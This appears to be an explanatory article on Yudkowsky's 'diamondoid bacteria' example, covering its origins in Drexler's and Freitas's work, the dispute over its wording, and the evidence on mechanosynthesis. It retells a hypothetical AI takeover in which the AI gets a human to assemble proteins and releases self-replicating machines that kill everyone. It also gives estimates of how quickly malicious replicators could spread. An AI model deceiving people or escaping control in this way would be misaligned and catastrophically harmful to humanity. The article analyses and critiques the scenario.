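# The "diamondoid bacteria" meme and the dispute over Yudkowsky's nanotechnology example

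## What is the "diamondoid bacteria" scenario, and where did it come from?

"Diamondoid bacteria" is Eliezer Yudkowsky's name for hypothetical microbe-sized machines, made of a diamond-like solid, that would copy themselves using only air and sunlight. No one has built such machines, but Yudkowsky uses them to illustrate how an artificial intelligence might kill every human at once.

Yudkowsky is an American writer and AI researcher who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, and started the community blog LessWrong. He argues that a superintelligence, meaning an AI far better than the best humans at nearly all mental work, would kill everyone if developers built it with anything like present methods.

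The machines come from an older idea, molecular nanotechnology, which is a proposal to build machines by placing atoms or molecules exactly where a design requires. The engineer Eric Drexler has championed it since the 1980s. Chemists today mostly put reactive substances into a liquid or gas and let the molecules collide at random. Drexler's followers hoped to replace these collisions with mechanosynthesis, in which a mechanical tip pushes a reactive atom or molecule into place to form a chemical bond. Enough tips working in parallel would make up a nanofactory, a hypothetical device that assembles products molecule by molecule, including copies of itself. The copying matters most here because it would let production grow quickly from a single nanofactory to an industrial scale.

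The computational physicist who blogs as titotal distinguishes two meanings of "diamondoid" in *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots* (2023). Most chemists use the word for a family of cage-shaped hydrocarbons, of which adamantane is the simplest. Advocates of molecular nanotechnology use it for any stiff, strong solid resembling diamond, including carbon nanotubes, silicon carbide and even sapphire, which contains no carbon. Yudkowsky follows the second usage. He uses "bacteria" even more loosely, since the machines would not be living cells. To titotal, the word is poetic licence, but also unwise because readers could mistake the coinage for an established scientific term.

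### Point 2 of "AGI Ruin"

The best-known version of the scenario comes from "AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities" (2022), Yudkowsky's numbered list of reasons to expect death from artificial general intelligence (AI with roughly the breadth of human thought). In point 2, he writes that a sufficiently capable mind needs only a "medium-bandwidth channel of causal influence" on the world, such as an internet connection, to reach "overpowering capabilities independent of human infrastructure".

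The last four words matter because an AI that wiped out humanity with a plague would still depend on power stations and chip factories that humans run. The example therefore needs a replacement for human industry as well as a weapon, and self-replicating machinery would serve as both.

In the story, the AI gets onto the internet and orders proteins from commercial laboratories. It bribes or persuades someone who doesn't know the client is an AI to combine them. The proteins form a first-stage nanofactory, which builds more capable machinery that then builds the diamondoid bacteria. These multiply in the open air using sunlight, carbon, hydrogen, oxygen and nitrogen. They may clump into miniature rockets or jets to catch the jet stream. They spread around the planet, enter people's bloodstreams and wait for a timer to run out. When it does, everybody on Earth dies within the same second.

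Yudkowsky recalls that critics used to attack the protein step, asking how even a superintelligence could work out the shape into which a protein folds. He says this objection has become less common since AlphaFold 2, the Google DeepMind program that predicts those shapes. That fairly answers the objection about prediction, but designing proteins that assemble themselves into a working factory would be a much bigger step than anything achieved with AlphaFold 2.

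Yudkowsky calls the story his "lower-bound model", a label that covers two claims. First, he thinks existing analyses show the minimum that nanotechnology could achieve, and that this minimum is already enough to kill everyone. He put the second claim most plainly in 2023 on Bankless, a cryptocurrency podcast, where, according to the *Full Transcript*, he ended the story with "That's the disaster scenario if it's as smart as I am." He reasoned that if a human could think of this plan, a superintelligence, which he defined for the hosts as something that beats all of human civilisation at every cognitive task, could find the same plan or a better one. Whatever it did, people would fare no better than they do in the story.

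Yudkowsky compares superintelligence to Stockfish, a leading chess program. Nobody weaker than Stockfish can say exactly what move it will make next, because anyone who could would play at least as well, but anyone can say that it will win. He claims that he can likewise be confident of the outcome with a superintelligence without knowing the steps it would take.

This reasoning holds only if the plan would work. If chemistry rules out the machines, the example doesn't establish a lower bound on what an AI could do, and Yudkowsky would need another plan to support one. The lower bound also doesn't show that an AI would want anyone dead, which he argues separately.

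### Drexler's "bacteria" and Freitas's aerovores

The machines, as distinct from the AI that builds them, come largely from the nanotechnology literature. Drexler made the comparison to microbes decades earlier, in *Engines of Creation* (1986), where he warned that tough, omnivorous "bacteria" could out-compete real bacteria, spread like blowing pollen and reduce the biosphere to dust in days. He used the quotation marks because he meant machines. Nanotechnologists came to call this danger "gray goo", and Drexler worried mainly that it might start with a laboratory accident.

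Drexler later changed his mind about runaway goo. According to University of Toronto Magazine, he and Chris Phoenix dismissed it as a myth in 2004, partly because the chemicals in living things vary too much for one replicator to feed on all of them. But that objection doesn't apply to a machine that feeds on air, because air is much the same everywhere.

Robert Freitas, who worked at Zyvex, a nanotechnology company in Texas, had already described such a machine in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations* (2000). In it, he tried to calculate how fast self-replicating machines could consume the living world ("ecophagy"). One of his cases was the "aerovore", an airborne machine that replicates using air and sunlight. He credits the word to J. Storrs Hall.

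The first difficulty is finding the right ingredients. Existing designs for diamondoid machine parts required eight elements, and two of the three parts that Freitas tabulated were more than half silicon, which is present in air only as dust. The third, a controller for fine motion, was 91 per cent CHON by weight. On that basis, he judged that an almost pure CHON replicator would be very difficult to build but theoretically possible.

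Freitas also anticipated the rockets. Air behaves like syrup for a machine this small, and he put its top speed at about 10 metres a second, roughly the speed of the wind. Very sophisticated machines might clump into larger craft and reach 100 to 1,000 metres a second.

Freitas also described a counterpart to the hidden wait in the bloodstream. Under the heading "malicious ecophagy", he wrote of machines that multiply as stealthily as they can, then stop multiplying and start destroying. He estimated that killing a 70-kilogram person in one second by boring through tissue would take about five trillion of them, or some 42 grams. If the victim's body had monitors that could detect a single milligram, any infestation small enough to escape them would need about 60 years to do the same damage. Yudkowsky's essay specifies no means of killing, so the figures do not transfer directly, but in both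 scenarios the machines are built, hide, and then strike.

### The two-day estimate

Freitas asked how long a single aerovore, a solar-powered machine, would take to multiply into a cloud that blocked sunlight over the whole Earth.

Freitas calculated that a smaller machine copies itself faster, because it has less to build relative to the surface that collects its carbon and light. By his estimate, a machine one micron in radius needs about 12,300 seconds to gather its carbon, and a machine a tenth as wide needs a tenth of the time. Collecting enough energy from sunlight takes a similar time. Ultraviolet light limits how small the machine can be, because it breaks chemical bonds and a very small machine has no room for a shield. Freitas gave his smallest plausible replicator, 59 nanometres in radius, a graphite shield about 215 nanometres thick. This brought the total radius to roughly 275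 nanometres and the replication time to 2,750 seconds, or 46 minutes.

Next comes the number of machines. They block the sky, to a rough approximation, when their combined cross-sections equal the surface area of the Earth. Dividing one by the other gives 4R²/r², where R is the Earth's radius and r the machine's, or about 2 × 10²⁷ machines. If the population grows exponentially from one, the time to reach a fraction f of that number is

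t = τ × ln(4fR²/r²)

where τ is the replication time. For a complete blackout f is 1, the logarithm comes to about 63, and 63 times 2,750 seconds is 2.0 days. For a dimming of 1 per cent, which Freitas took as the least that instruments of his day could detect, the answer is 1.85 days. Between the first detectable dimming and darkness lie about three and a half hours.

Nothing would be visible for nearly all of the two days. Starting with a million machines instead of one would bring the blackout sooner but would not change the warning time, because the last hundredfold increase, from 1 per cent to 100, would still take 2,750 seconds times the logarithm of 100.

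Two assumptions shorten the formula's estimate. The first is that each part of a new aerovore starts working as soon as it is finished, before the rest is built. Freitas expected that designers would usually prefer to complete a machine before having it replicate, in which case the population only doubles each cycle. With the same cycle time, the blackout would then take about 2.9 days, with five hours of warning. The formula also leaves out travel time. Freitas allowed 30 days for machines moving at wind speed to cover the globe from one release site, or six hours from 10,000 evenly spaced sites. The two-day figure therefore assumes either that someone has already scattered seed machines across the world or that the machines can fly much faster than the wind.

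These calculations all concern machines that nobody has built. The 2,750-second figure depends on assumed densities, efficiencies and energy requirements that no one has been able to check on a real replicator.

Freitas concluded that early detection was feasible and adequate defences were easy to conceive. More discriminating dust monitors might detect the machines at less than a hundred-millionth of their final mass, which by the same formula would lengthen the warning to about 14 hours. Once the machines shaded one another, their growth would stop being exponential, and they would need another 72 days to use up the carbon in the atmosphere. Meanwhile, defenders could launch 88 kilograms of non-replicating machines from each of a million sites and sweep all the air on Earth with a fine net in about 24 hours.

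Twenty-four hours is longer than either warning, so on these numbers the sky could go dark before the first sweep ended. The defence also depends on people having nanotechnology as advanced as the attacker's, with the equipment ready beforehand. In Yudkowsky's later scenario they have neither, because only the AI has the technology, so Freitas's optimism does not apply.

### Yudkowsky's reply in 2000

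Freitas thanked Yudkowsky, among others, for comments on earlier drafts, but the two disagreed. On 14 May 2000, Yudkowsky posted *Re: Freitas on Gray Goo* to the Extropians mailing list, an email forum for enthusiasts of radical technology. He sided with another member, Hal Finney, who had complained that the two sides in the paper were mismatched. The defenders ran an immune system that checked every cell on the planet, while the attackers were less efficient than green plants. Finney thought goo could have destroyed the world ten times over by the time anyone had built such defences.

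Yudkowsky added that the imagined battles were too simple. He doubted that military replicators would wait for a net to sweep them up, and argued that if sentry machines in the body could detect intruders, the intruders could presumably detect the sentries and hide. He compared the analysis to studying a computer's transistors, finding that the machine almost always rejects a wrong password, and concluding that the internet is secure.

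Yudkowsky's most technical objection was to Freitas's assumption that radiation disables an aerovore by breaking a single bond. He pointed out that this assumption is cautious when showing that such machines could exist, but incautious when estimating how fast they could multiply. A tougher machine needs less shielding, so it can be smaller and quicker. Freitas's own figures support this. For a machine that copies itself only once, tolerating 100 broken bonds instead of one reduces the minimum radius from 230 nanometres to 175. Yudkowsky wanted the calculation done for 1,000 or 10,000 broken bonds.

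Yet in 2000 he did not expect swarms of tiny weapons any time soon. He wrote that nanoscale combat would arrive "relatively late in the game", after diamondoid jet fighters and mass-produced nuclear weapons, which humanity would have to survive first. In the later scenario, the swarm comes almost at once. The two accounts are consistent because the earlier one described an arms race among humans, who would work up to the hardest designs in stages, whereas he thought a superintelligence would get there far faster.

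According to *Is rushing friendly AI our best hope of preventing grey goo*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Yudkowsky put the chance of human extinction from nanotechnology at 70 per cent or more in 1999, expected it between 2003 and 2015, and urged people to build a friendly AI in time to prevent it.

### From the ribosome to the bacteria

By 2006, nanotechnology had become the means by which an AI might kill people. A draft chapter by Yudkowsky (2006) for the book *Global Catastrophic Risks* already includes the mail-order proteins, the duped helper and a primitive molecular system that builds better ones. He guessed that the whole sequence might take a week. He added that the scenario was "strictly something I am thinking of" and that a faster mind might well improve on it, which is an early form of the lower-bound argument.

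The example next appeared in Yudkowsky's *The Robots, AI, and Unemployment Anti-FAQ*, which he had posted by late July 2013. An imaginary questioner asks how someone with a high-school education could compete with a superintelligence for work. Yudkowsky replies that it would not bother with jobs or money. It would use ordered proteins to make an artificial ribosome, an equivalent of the structure that builds proteins in living cells, and steer it with sound. That device would make second-stage nanotechnology, then third-stage, then diamondoid. He stops there because, from a human perspective, anything more advanced "is just overkill". This version does not mention bacteria, bloodstreams or a timer. The superintelligence rearranges atoms as it likes, including the atoms in people if its builders have made it badly.

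The phrase itself appeared eight years later, in a Twitter post of 15 September 2021, which is the earliest use titotal could find. A Google Scholar search for the exact phrase returned nothing. "AGI Ruin" brought it to a much larger audience in 2022.

On Bankless in 2023, Yudkowsky combined the old ribosome with the new bacteria. This ribosome builds with "covalently bonded diamondoid" instead of proteins that fold up and are held together by van der Waals forces. Covalent bonds are strong chemical bonds in which atoms share electrons, while van der Waals forces are weak attractions between molecules. The contrast is meant to explain why an AI would use diamondoid when biology already works, although a protein's chain is itself covalently bonded and only its folded shape depends on weaker forces. The ribosome builds "tiny diamondoid bacteria", they replicate from the air, and "a couple of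 days later" everyone falls over dead. Yudkowsky gave the hosts no calculation for the interval. It happens to match Freitas's two days, but Freitas was estimating the time needed to darken the sky, not to reach every bloodstream on Earth.

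## How did the phrase become a joke, and what does the joke claim?

Critics began mocking the phrase "diamondoid bacteria" in 2023, the year after "AGI Ruin" appeared. By then ChatGPT had brought talk of AI killing everyone to a much wider public. Few examples of the mockery have a known date and author, too few to show how common the joke is. Most of these are essays and forum comments rather than posts on X (formerly Twitter), and none is by an avowed accelerationist, someone who wants AI developed faster.

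People who laugh at the phrase may be making any of four complaints: that the term is invented jargon, that the machines are impossible, that the story skips the hard steps, or that nobody could test the prediction. One complaint can be right while the others are wrong. A badly named machine might still work, and a machine that is possible in principle might still be out of reach for an AI that has to start with mail-order proteins.

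The bluntest dismissal comes from Émile Torres, a philosopher and critic of effective altruism, a movement that funds much of the work on AI safety. According to *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots*, Torres called the idea "patently ridiculous" and treated the phrase as a reason to dismiss AI risk. The quotation is second-hand and does not appear in *Does AGI Really Threaten the Survival of the Species?*, Torres's 2023 Truthdig essay discussing the scenario.

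In the essay, Torres first quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom on hidden nanofactories that release nerve gas or mosquito-like robots from every square metre of the globe, then cites Yudkowsky's suggestion of a mild cold that alters the brain so that a certain musical tone makes people suggestible. The diamondoid bacteria come last, and Torres asks whether any of this makes sense or is "utter madness". Torres mainly objects that nobody has given a plausible account of how an AI would do these things, and makes no argument from chemistry.

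Torres also makes the complaint about testing. Defenders might say that a superintelligence's methods would look like magic to us, as an aeroplane would to a Neanderthal. Torres replies that once magic is allowed, anything is possible, including a magical AI that leaves everyone alive.

Torres's Truthdig essay quotes Yudkowsky saying that somebody calculated how long "aerovores" would take to blot out the sun, and that he thinks the answer was a couple of days. The essay doesn't follow this up, but the estimate is Freitas's, and it is probably also the source of the "couple of days" that Yudkowsky gave on Bankless. Yudkowsky's story therefore had more support than readers of the essay would guess. But Freitas calculated only how fast the machines would multiply if someone had already built one, so the story still lacked the evidence Torres wanted.

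Torres is less fair in suggesting that "doomers" might fall back on expected value, the argument that even a tiny chance of extinction deserves attention because so much is at stake. Torres answers that, by the same reasoning, people should never sneeze in case a sneeze blew up the universe. This is a reasonable reply to someone who thinks the danger is remote, but Yudkowsky does not think it is.

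### The dispute over invented jargon

Besides the empty Google Scholar search, titotal tried an ordinary web search in September 2023, which returned very few matches, all from Yudkowsky or people quoting him directly or indirectly. *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots* argues that readers who assume the phrase is an established term, look it up and find nothing will decide that the speaker is making things up.

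At least one reader had already reacted this way. Marcel D commented under the post that they had "long loathed" the term since realising that Yudkowsky "just made it up".

Yudkowsky's defenders answer that he made up only the name. They say other people had already proposed diamondoid mechanosynthesis, suggested using it to build tiny robots, and cited bacteria as proof that something similar can exist. In one exchange, a critic accepted this correction but called the scenario "mostly science fiction", because nobody was going to turn on GPT-5 and see diamondoid bacteria appear out of nowhere. The critic had first used the phrase to mock invented jargon, and now used it to mock the scenario's missing steps.

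The defenders are right that the ideas are older than the phrase, as Drexler's "bacteria" and Freitas's aerovores show. But titotal's practical point still holds, because a new name makes old ideas hard to trace. Another forum reader credited Yudkowsky with the idea of diamondoid machines that live on air and sunlight, then withdrew the remark after someone pointed to Freitas's paper. If Yudkowsky had written "aerovores" in "AGI Ruin", readers could have searched for the word and found Freitas's calculations.

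Andrew Clough offered a different defence under *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots*, arguing that "diamondoid" is ordinary English. The suffix "-oid" describes something that resembles the original without being it, so a beanbag might be called a "chairoid". Specialists often give everyday words narrower or stranger meanings. Physicists distinguish speed from velocity, which most people treat as synonyms, and astronomers count carbon as a metal. Clough agreed that writers should avoid a technical term when they know its technical meaning and have another word that works as well, but he didn't think using one in its plain sense was a very bad mistake.

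titotal replied that Clough had missed the complaint. There would have been nothing wrong with inventing a term for a wide class of structures, but chemists had used "diamondoid" for the adamantane family since the 1960s, and giving it a second meaning was "just sloppy and confusing". Clough was unmoved. He guessed that perhaps 100,000 people knew the chemical meaning and thought it useless to police everyone else. In his view, a word built by the normal rules, such as "unwelcomable", isn't really a new term even if no dictionary lists it.

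There is some tension in titotal's position, since the post itself calls inventing new terms "an extremely unwise move". The two complaints make sense if they concern different problems. The first is that looking up the whole phrase leads only to Yudkowsky, who is responsible for that problem. The second is that looking up "diamondoid" leads to the chemists' hydrocarbons, a problem he inherited from the nanotechnology advocates.

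Clough's defence works best for readers who know no chemistry, because they will take "diamondoid" to mean "like diamond", which is roughly what Yudkowsky intended. It works less well for chemists and materials scientists, the readers he most needed to persuade, because they are the most likely to know the other meaning. As titotal warned, someone with a dictionary could easily use the loose definition against the people who rely on it.

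Yudkowsky joined the discussion on 8 November 2023. He wrote that he had mostly switched to saying "covalently bonded" bacteria, because "diamondoid" made people panic about the lack of any known way to build diamond's carbon lattice by mechanosynthesis. He said that by "diamondoid" he meant tightly covalently bonded carbon, hydrogen, oxygen and nitrogen (CHON), the four elements the machines would take from the air.

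That definition answers one objection, since a machine made of four elements need not be pure diamond. But the new label, "covalently bonded bacteria", is worse than the old one. It omits the key word "tightly", and ordinary bacteria are also full of covalent bonds, so the label doesn't distinguish the imagined machines from real organisms.

### From the wording to the machines

The new wording led to harsher mockery. In December 2023, titotal posted a follow-up article to awful.systems, a forum largely hostile to Yudkowsky, and introduced it as a reply to his claim that biology doesn't use covalent bonds, which titotal called "one of the dumbest and most obviously false claims Yudkowsky has ever made". Titotal had been polite about Yudkowsky's wording on the Effective Altruism Forum, but joked on awful.systems that "everything I learned not to do" came from the Sequences, the essays by Yudkowsky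 on which LessWrong was founded.

The longest replies came from a commenter called skillissuer, who claimed to be an organic chemist. Skillissuer at first agreed with Yudkowsky that some proteins hold their shape mainly through forces weaker than covalent bonds, although these are mostly hydrogen bonds, attractions between charges, and the tendency of oily parts to avoid water. But proteins that provide mechanical strength, such as collagen and keratin, have continuous covalent strands running through them. Another commenter charitably suggested that Yudkowsky had made the science wrong by simplifying it for a popular audience.

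Then the chemist read more of Yudkowsky's comments and became much ruder, comparing him to a cultist and dismissing the whole subject as "nanomachine drivel". The chemist now objected to the machines themselves, arguing that they would break and be hard to repair, and that making carbon bonds in a regular lattice would be very difficult. These are serious objections to feasibility. The chemist also theorized that Yudkowsky became overconfident because he never had a laboratory experiment prove him wrong, but this has no bearing on feasibility, and the chemist admitted to having no expertise in psychology.

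The chemist thought the biggest gap was probably that nobody had explained where the energy would come from. But "AGI Ruin" names sunlight as the source, and Freitas had estimated how long a machine would need to collect enough of it. A fairer objection is that neither "AGI Ruin" nor Freitas had a tested design for machinery to collect it.

Some people who fear AI also doubt the machines, so a speaker who uses the mocking label may still be worried about AI. Mikola Lysenko, a commenter on LessWrong, doubted that the "diamondoid nanobot apocalypse" was feasible but remained "generally worried about AI".

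### Mockery after the 2025 book

In September 2025, Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that a superintelligence built by anyone would kill everyone. Torres attacked the book the following month in *Under a Mask of AI Doomerism, the Familiar Face of Eugenics*, published in Truthdig. Torres ridiculed Yudkowsky's record as a forecaster, including a prediction that nanotechnology would suddenly emerge and kill everyone by 2010, but did not use the phrase "diamondoid bacteria".

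Yudkowsky's 1999 forecasts were slightly less definite than that. He guessed that molecular nanotechnology would arrive "no later than 2010", and he thought extinction likely rather than certain. Still, the technology didn't arrive, which is a fair reason to distrust his sense of how soon it might.

In the essay, Torres conceded that an uncontrollable superintelligence would probably annihilate everyone, perhaps as carelessly as people destroy an ant colony to pave a road, though Torres thought such an AI was nowhere close. In 2023, Torres had objected that nobody could say how an AI would do it, but by 2025 Torres accepted the conclusion without asking for a method. The remaining disagreement was that Yudkowsky and Soares think controlling a superintelligence is possible in principle, while Torres does not.

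The complaint about missing steps continued after the phrase fell out of use. In September 2026, areoform, a commenter on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, blamed AI doom stories on "industrial illiteracy" and asked, "Have you ever tried making a lightbulb?" The comment was mainly about engineered germs and never mentioned diamondoid. areoform granted that the worst case could happen, but only after a great many costly physical steps that no amount of computing could eliminate. Another user replied that destroying things is generally easier than creating them, and suggested that an AI might attack critical infrastructure instead.

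### Jokes among the worried

Joe Carlsmith, who then worked for the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, takes the danger from AI seriously but still found the imagery hard to believe. In his 2023 essay *Predictable updating about AI risk*, he recalls that nuclear war made him think of flames and charred cities, and AI risk of "um … nano-bots?" One night at the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre in Oxford, he asked a passer-by in the kitchen how to picture an AI killing everyone, and the person answered "whirling knives". Carlsmith lists the knives, along with diamondoid bacteria and paper clips, among the things that made the risk feel unreal to him.

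The comments on the essay include a similar joke: "The nanobots, from the bloodstream, in the parlor, Professor Plum." It turns the scenario into an accusation from the murder-mystery board game Cluedo. The next line is an objection that it could have been Colonel Mustard. The joke is about the absurdity of naming the exact weapon in a murder that hasn't happened, and it includes none of the four complaints.

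Carlsmith reports a gut feeling that nanobots are unreal, which he has come to trust less. He doesn't make any of the four complaints either. He had expected language models to improve quickly, yet the latest ones still startled him when he tried them. He had also expected researchers to put artificial characters into simulated towns, but was still surprised when a paper described 25 of them holding a Valentine's Day party. If he could be surprised by things he had already predicted, his feeling that nanobots were unreal was weak evidence about them. He still thinks gut feelings can be important signals, and warns that people who urge others to ignore them are sometimes trying to get past a useful defence.

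He also offers a test for anyone inclined to laugh. A person's probability for an event today should equal the average of the probabilities they expect to hold later, after seeing more evidence. Because probabilities can't be negative, the chance that a person's estimate will ever double can't be more than half. Someone who puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at 1 per cent should therefore see at most a 50 per cent chance of ever raising that estimate to 2 per cent, and at most a 10 per cent chance of ever raising it to 10 per cent. The test applies to AI catastrophe in general and doesn't support diamondoid bacteria in particular.

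## Could machines like this be built?

No known law of physics forbids a self-copying diamondoid machine, but nobody has come close to making one. In *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots*, titotal judged how far off such a machine was in 2023 by tracing the history of the Nanofactory Collaboration, a group that tried to turn Drexler's proposals into laboratory work. Its chief members were Freitas and Ralph Merkle, another nanotechnology theorist.

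The collaboration began in the early 2000s with a four-step plan: get mechanosynthesis working on diamond, assemble complex structures under program control, run many tips in parallel, and build a nanofactory. The members hoped to finish the first three steps by 2023 and to have nanofactories on the market by 2030. They never had the money they wanted, and nearly all of them were theorists. As far as titotal could tell, every publication they listed was theoretical or computational.

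### Putting down two carbon atoms

The first task was to place a pair of carbon atoms, called a dimer, on a diamond surface. The tip has to bond chemically with the dimer and break that bond at the right moment, because friction doesn't really exist for single atoms and so can't hold them the way it holds a brick in a bricklayer's hand. titotal compares this to laying bricks by gluing your hand to the brick, gluing the brick to the foundation and then ripping your hand away.

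In 2004 the collaboration simulated a tip made of adamantane-like cages, with germanium or silicon atoms replacing two of the corner carbons and holding the dimer. The researchers hoped this would make the dimer come off more easily. They calculated the energy at each stage with density functional theory, a standard approximate method for calculating how electrons are distributed.

When the tip was lowered, the dimer bonded to the diamond as intended, releasing about 3 electronvolts (eV). Most chemical bonds take a few eV to break. Withdrawing the tip and leaving the dimer behind took about 5 eV. A machine could supply that energy by pulling, but pulling doesn't determine which bonds break. Pulling the dimer back off the diamond took less energy than leaving it there, so the tip tended to come away with the dimer still attached.

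When the researchers simulated the withdrawal, the germanium tip failed four times out of five and the silicon tip failed every time. They considered the germanium tip too unreliable for manufacturing but good enough for a proof of concept. They attributed its successes to the 17 eV of internal energy in the simulated atoms, which could sometimes carry the dimer over the extra barrier.

Using many tips together could also make them useless. Two loaded tips that met would fuse at their dimers, and a tip could tear hydrogen atoms from its neighbour. Engineers might avoid these accidents by keeping the tips apart, but a nanofactory would need huge numbers of them working at once.

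titotal also mentions a later simulation in which the germanium tip placed the dimer reliably. This is probably *Theoretical Analysis of Diamond Mechanosynthesis. Part III* (2006), which reported that the germanium tip would work at up to 300 kelvin, about room temperature, while the silicon tip was controllable at 80 kelvin but not at 300. The simulated germanium tip even slotted a third dimer between two that were already in place. It could miss its target by no more than half an ångström in one direction, about a third of the length of a carbon bond in diamond. titotal found it strange that the dimer would end up in the higher-energy position every time, but didn't know enough about the method to reject the result.

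### Ten months on diamond

Philip Moriarty, a physicist at the University of Nottingham, led the only experimental team to join the collaboration, although he had criticised the whole programme in a 2004 debate and called even the dimer reaction "practically near-impossible". He had lost count of his experiments that failed because a molecule he was pushing across a surface stuck permanently to the tip.

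The diamond project started in 2008. After ten months, the team had only a few poorly resolved images from an atomic force microscope, which maps a surface by sensing the forces on a fine tip. Moriarty told titotal that the main trouble was the tip. Its last few atoms have to be arranged correctly, and they often get knocked out of place. On silicon, a researcher can restore them with a voltage pulse or by pressing the tip into the surface. Diamond is too hard for that, so the researcher has to move the tip to a metal sample, repair it there and bring it back. Good diamond surfaces are also much harder to prepare than silicon ones.

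By 2023, titotal knew of only one group that had imaged the diamond surface atom by atom with this kind of microscope. Without such an image, nobody could tell whether a dimer had landed in the right place. The Nottingham team moved to silicon, where it used a tip to operate a tiny mechanical switch but did not deposit any atoms. titotal concluded that the calculations about the best tip for diamond were useless for building a nanofactory, at least until imaging improved.

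titotal asked Moriarty about Yudkowsky's scenario. "We are a long, long, loooong way" from it, he replied. In the 33 years since IBM researchers had spelled out the company's initials in xenon atoms, nobody had used a scanning probe to assemble even a rudimentary three-dimensional structure. Researchers had pushed, pulled and slid atoms across surfaces, but routinely picking one up and dropping it was much harder.

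titotal guessed that nanofactories would take at least 60 years at the current rate of research, if they ever came, and would probably not be made of diamondoid, because so many other materials are available. The post also points to the enthusiasts' poor record. Yudkowsky's 1999 guess of 2010 shortened Drexler's estimate, which in 1995 had been roughly 2015, because he suspected that progress had speeded up. These misses count against forecasts of human research more than against claims about what a superintelligence could do.

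### Carbon on silicon

titotal could find hardly any mention of diamond mechanosynthesis after 2013 and described the research as "fairly dead". In fact, it had moved into a private company. According to Somewhereville's *Frontiers of Longevity Science*, the chemist Damian Allis joined a firm called Nanofactory Corporation in 2008. The Canadian Bank Note Company bought it in 2017, and it became CBN Nano Technologies, based in Ottawa. As Allis explains in Somewhereville's *Molecular Tools for Non-Planar Surface Chemistry* (2025), patent applications had taken the place of journal articles. titotal's 60 years therefore rested on a rate of research that looked slower from outside than it was.

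CBN's experiments use an unusual form of scanning tunnelling microscope. An ordinary one passes a sharp metal tip over a surface and measures the tiny current that crosses the gap. Researchers seldom know exactly how the atoms at the end of the tip are arranged, and the arrangement can change during an experiment. CBN instead moves a broad, flat silicon chip over a second surface that holds many tall molecules, each of which can both image the chip and alter it. Chemists make these molecules to a known design, and when one has been used up, the team moves to another. This method avoids much of the trouble Moriarty had with tips, but the chip being altered is still silicon.

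The team first used these tools to pull single hydrogen atoms off the chip, with the voltage set to zero so that movement alone drove the reaction. According to calculations in Somewhereville's *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication* (2026), this works because the hydrogen faces an energy barrier of about 1.2 eV at a larger separation, but the barrier disappears when the surfaces come close enough. The method succeeded in 27 of 28 trials, according to Biostasis' *Mechanosynthesis*, an article in a cryonics newsletter. Supporters of cryonics hope that nanotechnology will one day repair frozen bodies.

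The next step was to place carbon. *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM* (Cowie, Deimert and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool much like the one in the old simulations. It has an adamantane cage with one germanium atom, which carries two carbon atoms capped with iodine. Freitas and Merkle are among the paper's authors.

The team covered the silicon chip with hydrogen to keep it from reacting, then removed two hydrogen atoms to leave a pair of reactive sites. They stripped the iodine from the tool, lined it up with the sites, set the voltage to zero and brought the surfaces together. After each approach they pulled back and took an image. They repeated this, moving 50 trillionths of a metre closer each time, until the image changed. By then the carbon had bonded to the silicon and broken away from the germanium.

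This worked in 184 of 197 attempts, or 93 per cent. The team placed nine carbon pairs in the shape of an X and added second pairs to existing ones to make chains of four carbon atoms. The last step in making two such chains side by side worked in 27 of 32 attempts, or 84 per cent. At the experiment's temperature of 4 kelvin (−269°C), single pairs stayed in place for days to weeks.

The result bears on titotal's doubt about the later simulation. Cowie and colleagues calculated that the carbon's bond to the germanium was slightly stronger than its bond to the silicon, at 5.200 eV against 5.139. Judging by those strengths, the tool should take the carbon back at least half the time, but it rarely did. The experiments show that the germanium bond usually breaks first, which the calculated strengths don't explain. In the team's simulation, the free end of the carbon pair swings down to the second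 reactive site only after that break, and the transfer as a whole releases energy. According to the 2004 calculation, leaving the pair behind on diamond requires energy, so success on silicon doesn't guarantee success on diamond.

Preparing the surface mattered as much as the tool. *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication* (Blue, Morin and colleagues, 2026) reports that on bare silicon the same tool deposited carbon in only 107 of 197 attempts, about 54 per cent. In many of the others it pulled out a silicon atom instead. The team then redesigned the tool to remove silicon atoms, replacing the germanium with carbon to make a stronger bond and shortening the legs. The new version removed a silicon atom in 63 of 63 attempts at 4 kelvin and 100 of 100 at 77 kelvin, though a hundred successes in a row are still compatible with a true failure rate of nearly 4 per cent. The team could also spot a stray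 silicon atom and remove it, which is a simple kind of error correction.

All these results come from one company that hopes to sell the technology and keeps the underlying data private, so independent replication would be valuable. If the results hold up, Moriarty's statement that nobody can routinely pick up and drop atoms is out of date, at least for carbon pairs on silicon. titotal's remark that the researchers never deposited a few carbon atoms on diamond is still true.

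### From four atoms to a replicator

Biostasis presents the experiments as a victory for Drexler over Richard Smalley, a Nobel-winning chemist. In a well-known debate, Smalley argued that a mechanical "finger" could not release a reactive fragment where its operator wanted it, a problem he called "sticky fingers". CBN's tools do release their fragments, so the problem cannot apply to all chemistry.

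But this is still very far from Yudkowsky's machines. CBN works in an ultra-high vacuum, performs one operation at a time and uses up a tool with each carbon pair it places. At 93 per cent reliability, the chance of placing a hundred pairs correctly in a row, without repairs, is about one in a thousand. A solid diamond ball the size of Freitas's smallest aerovore, not counting the aerovore's shield, would contain about 150 million atoms.

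The company's arrangement only partly solves the problem of tips ruining one another. The iodine caps keep the tools inactive until the team needs them, and each tool stays fixed to its surface. The tools must also be sparse, because the images they produce would otherwise overlap, but a nanofactory would need them packed densely.

Biostasis points out that a product doesn't have to work under the conditions it was made in. Computer chips, for example, are made in vacuum chambers and clean rooms but run in ordinary offices. This helps with most imagined uses of nanotechnology, but much less with diamondoid bacteria. A machine that copies itself in the open air is its own factory, so it would need a working vacuum chamber inside it and tips that stay accurate at air temperature. The 2006 simulation gives some hope that tips could be accurate at that temperature, but CBN has placed carbon only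 at 4 kelvin.

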